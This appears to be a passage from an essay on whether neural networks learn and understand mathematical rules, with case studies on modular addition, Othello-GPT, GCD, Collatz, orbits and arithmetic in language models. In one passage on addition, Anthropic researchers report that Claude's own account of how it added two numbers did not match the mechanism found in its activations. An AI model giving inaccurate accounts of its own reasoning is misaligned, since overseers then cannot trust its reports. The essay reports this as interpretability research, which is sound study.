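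Of the networks described so far, the one for modular addition has the best evidence that it uses the recovered rule, because Nanda and colleagues could replace most of its hidden units with formulas. There is good evidence that the quiver network's activations correlate with Vatne's rule and some evidence that it uses the rule, but the network's accuracy falls on larger graphs, so it extends the rule only approximately. The zeta-map network follows at best a rough version of the algorithm it inspired. The group networks that Kvinge and colleagues trained gave the same answer for a + b and b + a more often than chance, even for elements missing from training, but showed no sign of a rule for the identity element. None of these teams reported testing whether their network could use its rule for a different task.

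### The case for understanding

Those who credit the model with understanding point out that nobody labelled the recovered structure in the training data, that it is compact, and that changing it changes the output. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn these observations into a philosophical argument. They take understanding something to mean seeing how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it keeps track of facts, and principled understanding if it has a rule that unifies many facts.

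Their main example of keeping track of facts is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Each move places a disc on an 8 × 8 board and flips the opponent's discs that it traps, so a disc can change colour many times. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but non-linear probes could read the contents of the squares from its activations, with error rates as low as 1.7%. When the researchers changed the activations so that a disc appeared to have the other colour, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board. It also chose legal moves in games that began with an opening missing from its training data. These results are evidence that, in this one network, the activations correlate with the state of the board, the network uses that information to choose moves, and its ability extends modestly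 beyond the games it was trained on.

Beckmann and Queloz use the modular-addition network as their example of principled understanding. They argue that its circuit functionally satisfies the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, because it relies on true trigonometric identities, unifies many separate facts, and gives correct answers in new cases.

The compactness matters because it distinguishes calculating an answer from looking it up. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that appears intelligent but only looks up every answer in an enormous table. A network that had memorised the whole table for addition modulo 113 would answer exactly as well as one that adds angles. If understanding depends on how a system reaches its answers, we have to look inside the two networks to tell them apart.

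The modular-addition network is a very limited example. It has inputs only for the numbers 0 to 112, so it cannot add larger numbers or work modulo 114. We would hesitate to say a pupil understood modular addition if they could add hours on a 12-hour clock but not on a 24-hour clock. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding "crystallized" because it is fixed when training ends, and they treat the ability to find a new rule for a new problem as a separate question.

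### Greatest common divisors without Euclid

A network can also be accurate by learning a different rule from the textbook one. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to a million. The usual method is Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and replaces the larger number with the remainder. For 45 and 30, the remainder is 15, and since 15 divides 30 exactly, the GCD is 15.

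The transformers received each number as a list of digits in some base. In base 10, the model was right for 84.7% of random pairs, which looks like a fair attempt at the GCD. Charton then tabulated its predictions by the true GCD and found that three rules describe nearly all of them:

1. The model gives the same answer to all pairs with the same GCD.
2. It can only be right if the GCD is a product of primes that divide the base.
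3. Otherwise, it gives the largest number it has learned that divides the GCD.

In base 10, the model had learned 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 5, 25 and their products. These rules give the following answers:

| Pair | True GCD | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 and 18 | 6 | 2 |
| 30 and 45 | 15 | 5 |
| 21 and 42 | 21 | 1 |

In base 10, a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by 2 or 5, but not whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. The base-10 model's accuracy is high because large GCDs are rare. Two random numbers have GCD $k$ with probability $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, so always answering 1 is right 61% of the time. For the 13 GCDs up to 100 that the model gets right, these probabilities add up to 84%, nearly all of its measured accuracy. The best of these models, which used base 420, was right for 96.8% of random pairs but could produce only 38 of the first 100 GCDs.

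Charton writes that the model can tell whether two pairs have the same GCD. The model's predictions do not show this, because in base 10 it answers 1 for pairs with GCDs of 1, 3 and 7. Its rule is still genuine mathematics, since a GCD is the product of the prime powers that two numbers share, and the model multiplies the ones it can detect. A researcher who probed only for powers of 2 and 5 would find an apparently perfect match with the theory.

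When Charton included many more small numbers in the training data, the base-10 model went from 13 correct GCDs to 48. With more large GCDs as well, the best model reached 91 of the first 100. Models with large bases sometimes learned a new prime late and suddenly. After a long period with no apparent progress, one model in base 1000 went from 0.2% to 93% accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 in five passes of 300,000 examples. But these models were still adding entries to a list rather than learning a method that works for every pair, as Euclid's algorithm does.

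### Squarefree numbers and parity

A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. The Möbius function $\mu(n)$ is 0 if $n$ is not squarefree. Otherwise it is 1 if $n$ has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so $\mu(12) = 0$, $\mu(6) = 1$ and $\mu(30) = -1$. *An Algorithm to Generate Square-Free Numbers and to Compute the Moebius Function* (2011) notes that nobody at the time could compute $\mu(n)$ significantly faster than by factoring $n$. A small network that computed $\mu(n)$ accurately for large numbers would therefore be a major discovery.

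Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, trained small transformers on the Möbius function and on the simpler question of whether a number is squarefree. The models had some success at recognising squarefree numbers, and Lowry-Duda suggests that they may have learned part of the Chinese remainder theorem. However, a number's parity is also very informative, because about 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, compared with 41% of even numbers. Answering "squarefree" for every odd number and "not squarefree" for every even one would be right about 70% of the time, up from 61% for always answering "squarefree".

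A network that used only parity would classify 9 as squarefree and 10 as not squarefree, both wrongly. Its activations would still correlate with whether a number is squarefree, so a probe for that property would beat the majority baseline by about nine percentage points. Testing the probe separately on odd and even numbers would reveal the shortcut, because within each group it could do no better than always giving the more common answer.

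### Collatz loops that end too early

In a Collatz sequence, an even number $n$ is followed by $n/2$ and an odd number by $(3n+1)/2$. Mathematicians have long conjectured that every such sequence reaches 1. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, to make several steps at once. Starting from an odd number, the model has to apply the odd rule until the result is even, then halve until the result is odd again. With $k$ odd steps and $k'$ halvings, the answer is

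$$\kappa(n) = \frac{(3/2)^k(n+1)-1}{2^{k'}}.$$

For example, 7 leads to 11, 17, 26 and then 13, so $k = 3$, $k' = 1$ and the answer is 13.

Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32, but all the models learned the task in the same way, one combination of $k$ and $k'$ at a time, starting with the shortest loops. Each combination accounts for $1/2^{k+k'}$ of all odd numbers, so accuracy jumped from one fixed level to the next. The base-3 model had learned only $k = k' = 1$, which covers 25% of odd numbers. The base-11 model had also learned $k = 2$ with $k' = 1$, for a total of 37.5%.

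The errors were just as regular. When the second loop was longer than a model had learned, the model usually stopped halving too early. The base-11 model halves only once, which gives these results:

| $n$ | Odd steps | Halvings needed | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 13 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Charton and Narayanan conclude that the models do not rely on shortcuts and have learned "deep mathematical properties" of the problem. They also call the results disappointing, because every model handles only short loops. Both judgements are reasonable. A correct calculation that stops too soon is much better than a guess, and the mistakes show that the models know the formula. But no model learned to "repeat until the number is even", which is the part that makes the rule general.

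Lack of exposure does not fully explain the errors on long loops. The base-24 model was never right when $k$ was 11 or more. One odd number in 1,024 has a first loop that long, so the 300 million training examples would have included about 290,000 such numbers.

The balance of the training examples still affected accuracy. When Charton and Narayanan trained models on equal numbers of examples with each $k$ from 1 to 16, the base-24 model reached 100% on the ordinary test, while models with odd bases fell to almost zero. The perfect score doesn't establish that the base-24 model had learned to repeat a step as often as necessary, because only one odd number in 65,536 has $k$ above 16, and a test set of 100,000 would include one or two. A test using only numbers with $k = 17$ or $18$ would be easy to make and much more informative.

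### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested directly for generality. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of planetary positions. On new systems, it predicted the next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The orbits follow from Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a sun and a planet with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

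$$F \propto \frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer (trained it further on a small new dataset) to predict this force, but its predictions were poor. They also ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions, on five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, and none resembled Newton's law. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions in all five samples.

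The comparison slightly favors the simple model, which received the masses directly. A planet's orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, so nobody could work out the size of the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again found a wrong formula. The results are good evidence that the transformer did not have Newton's law in a form it could easily reuse, but weaker evidence that it had learned nothing general about orbits.

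Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on networks trained to play Othello. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and looked at its predictions for other games. If the network relied on the board, two games that reached the same board by different moves should get the same prediction. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the trained transformer scored 0.703, while a transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.708.

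A low score can also mean that the activations contain more than the board, such as the order of the moves, and the fine-tuning may have used that extra information. Other results in the same paper suggest that training on Othello taught the transformer something reusable. The trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time after being fine-tuned to judge which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one given the same fine-tuning.

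When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the full board, the networks often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one. To predict the next legal move, a network only needs to distinguish boards that allow different moves. Similarly, a network could fail to separate two cases of a theorem that always lead to the same label, because training gives it no reason to.

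### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own randomly chosen vector, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. After training, a linear probe for an interval's position had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A network that represents position this poorly cannot compute distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on distance.

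Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the network could use, and used linear probes to look for forces and the measurements of an ellipse. Every planet moves in an ellipse (Kepler's first law), so a network can predict a planet's orbit by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions.

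| Past positions visible | $R^2$ for forces | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The researchers conclude that a short memory leads a network to Newton's description and a long one to Kepler's. The network with the long memory made better predictions, but it would have failed a test for Newton's law alone because it had learned a different true theorem.

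The force result is less surprising than it looks. For a small time step $\Delta t$, the positions of a planet satisfy

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$ and predicts $r_{t+1}$ accurately has to add the last term in some form. A weighted sum of the three positions then gives the acceleration, so a linear probe could find the force wherever the network stores its inputs and its prediction together. In these simulations, the sun also had the same mass every time, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues relied on probes to identify forces and ellipses. To see whether the short-memory network has Newton's law in a reusable form, they could fine-tune it on a few forces, as Vafa and colleagues did, and check its predictions for suns of different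 masses.

### Addition inside language models

Language models learn from written explanations of arithmetic as well as examples, so they could in principle satisfy all four claims. According to several studies summarised by Beckmann and Queloz, including one by Kantamneni and Tegmark, these models add ordinary numbers using waves of several frequencies, much like the modular-addition network. Nikankin and colleagues describe the arithmetic they found as a "bag of heuristics". The two descriptions are compatible, because a wave that repeats every ten numbers tracks the last digit, while a much slower wave tracks the rough size of the number.

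Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59. One mechanism estimated the sum at about 92, another computed its last digit, 5, and a third computed its last two digits, 95. Together they gave the correct answer, 95.

Whether this is a trick or an algorithm depends on how reliable the parts are. Suppose a model had only an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5. It could answer 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This method always works if the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by exactly 10. If a model made unusually many errors of exactly 10, that would be good evidence that it adds this way.

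Anthropic's researchers also reported in 2025 that when they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but it differs from the one they had traced in the model's activations. We usually assume that a person who can state and apply a rule understands it. But a language model may have learned to state the rule from textbooks in its training data and may produce the answer through a separate mechanism, so a good explanation is weak evidence of how it computed the answer.

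Kvinge and colleagues first compared hidden vectors for the two orders of a sum in a 2025 study of commutativity in language models. High similarity between the vectors for 30 + 45 and 45 + 30 would show only a correlation. To test whether the model uses what these vectors share, a researcher would have to change that shared part and see whether both answers change together.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of their gravity test on three leading mid-2025 language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. But the prompt called the forces "outcomes" and didn't mention gravity, so the models had to recognise the law as well as apply it. The test used only five solar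 systems per model, and much stronger models are now available, so the result has little bearing on current systems.

### What sceptics find missing

Beckmann and Queloz also discuss an objection based on climate models. A suitable classifier could find jet streams in a climate simulation's data, even though no single variable represents them, yet nobody thinks that the simulation understands jet streams. According to the objection, finding a board in Othello-GPT with a probe likewise doesn't show that the model understands the board.

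They have three answers. The first is that a later study found the board with linear probes, so the network stores it in a simple form. The second is that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, in an arrangement that resembles the board. This is the weakest answer, because Li and colleagues found a fainter version of the arrangement even when they trained probes on random projections of the moves. The third is that changing the stored board changes the moves. This is good evidence that the network uses the board, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. If a scientist shifted the jet stream in a simulation, the forecast would change in the right way too, and we still wouldn't say that the simulation understood the jet stream. The simulation lacks generality, since it cannot use the jet stream to answer a different kind of question.

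The computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet argue that language models combine heuristics or stored program templates, and have trouble working out a new principle when they need one. Beckmann and Queloz accept much of this, but reply that a stored procedure can still embody a form of understanding.

Some researchers are more worried that language models run many mechanisms side by side, good and bad, with no apparent central control. One set of studies found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The models were therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all vegetations are institutions", than a valid one about fruit. Finding a circuit for a theorem shows that the model can apply the theorem, but not that the circuit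 decides the answer in every case. To check that, researchers have to test the model on inputs where its other mechanisms would lead to a different answer.

### Why a known theorem is an easier target

When a theorem is already known, researchers can measure how much of it a method recovers and count the false leads. But they can also use the theorem to decide where to look, which they couldn't do with an undiscovered one.

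The Othello studies show how much it can help to know the game already. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes did badly. A second team, led by Neel Nanda, labelled the same discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes became almost perfect. Whose disc it is depends on both its colour and whose turn it is, and a linear probe generally cannot combine two such facts. The researchers could try the new labels because they knew the game, whereas someone with only the lists of moves would first have had to come up with the idea of a board.

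The other tests in this section have the same limitation. Vafa and colleagues must specify the law or set of states before testing for it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they need to know what to look for when using their probes. Charton's study of the GCD came closer to discovery, because Charton found the three rules in a table of the model's predictions and they were not the textbook method. But the table was easy to interpret only because Charton had sorted the pairs by their true GCD.

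Language models complicate the test further, because their training data may already contain the theorem. A small network trained only on quivers avoids this problem, but systems such as PatternMiner use a language-model agent to interpret their results. When the agent rediscovers a published inequality, it may be reproducing the inequality from its training text rather than inferring it from the data. A fairer test of discovery would use theorems proved after the language model's training ended. Researchers would train a small network on examples, give the agent the network's activations but no access to the literature, and count how often the agent stated the theorem correctly and how often it proposed something false.
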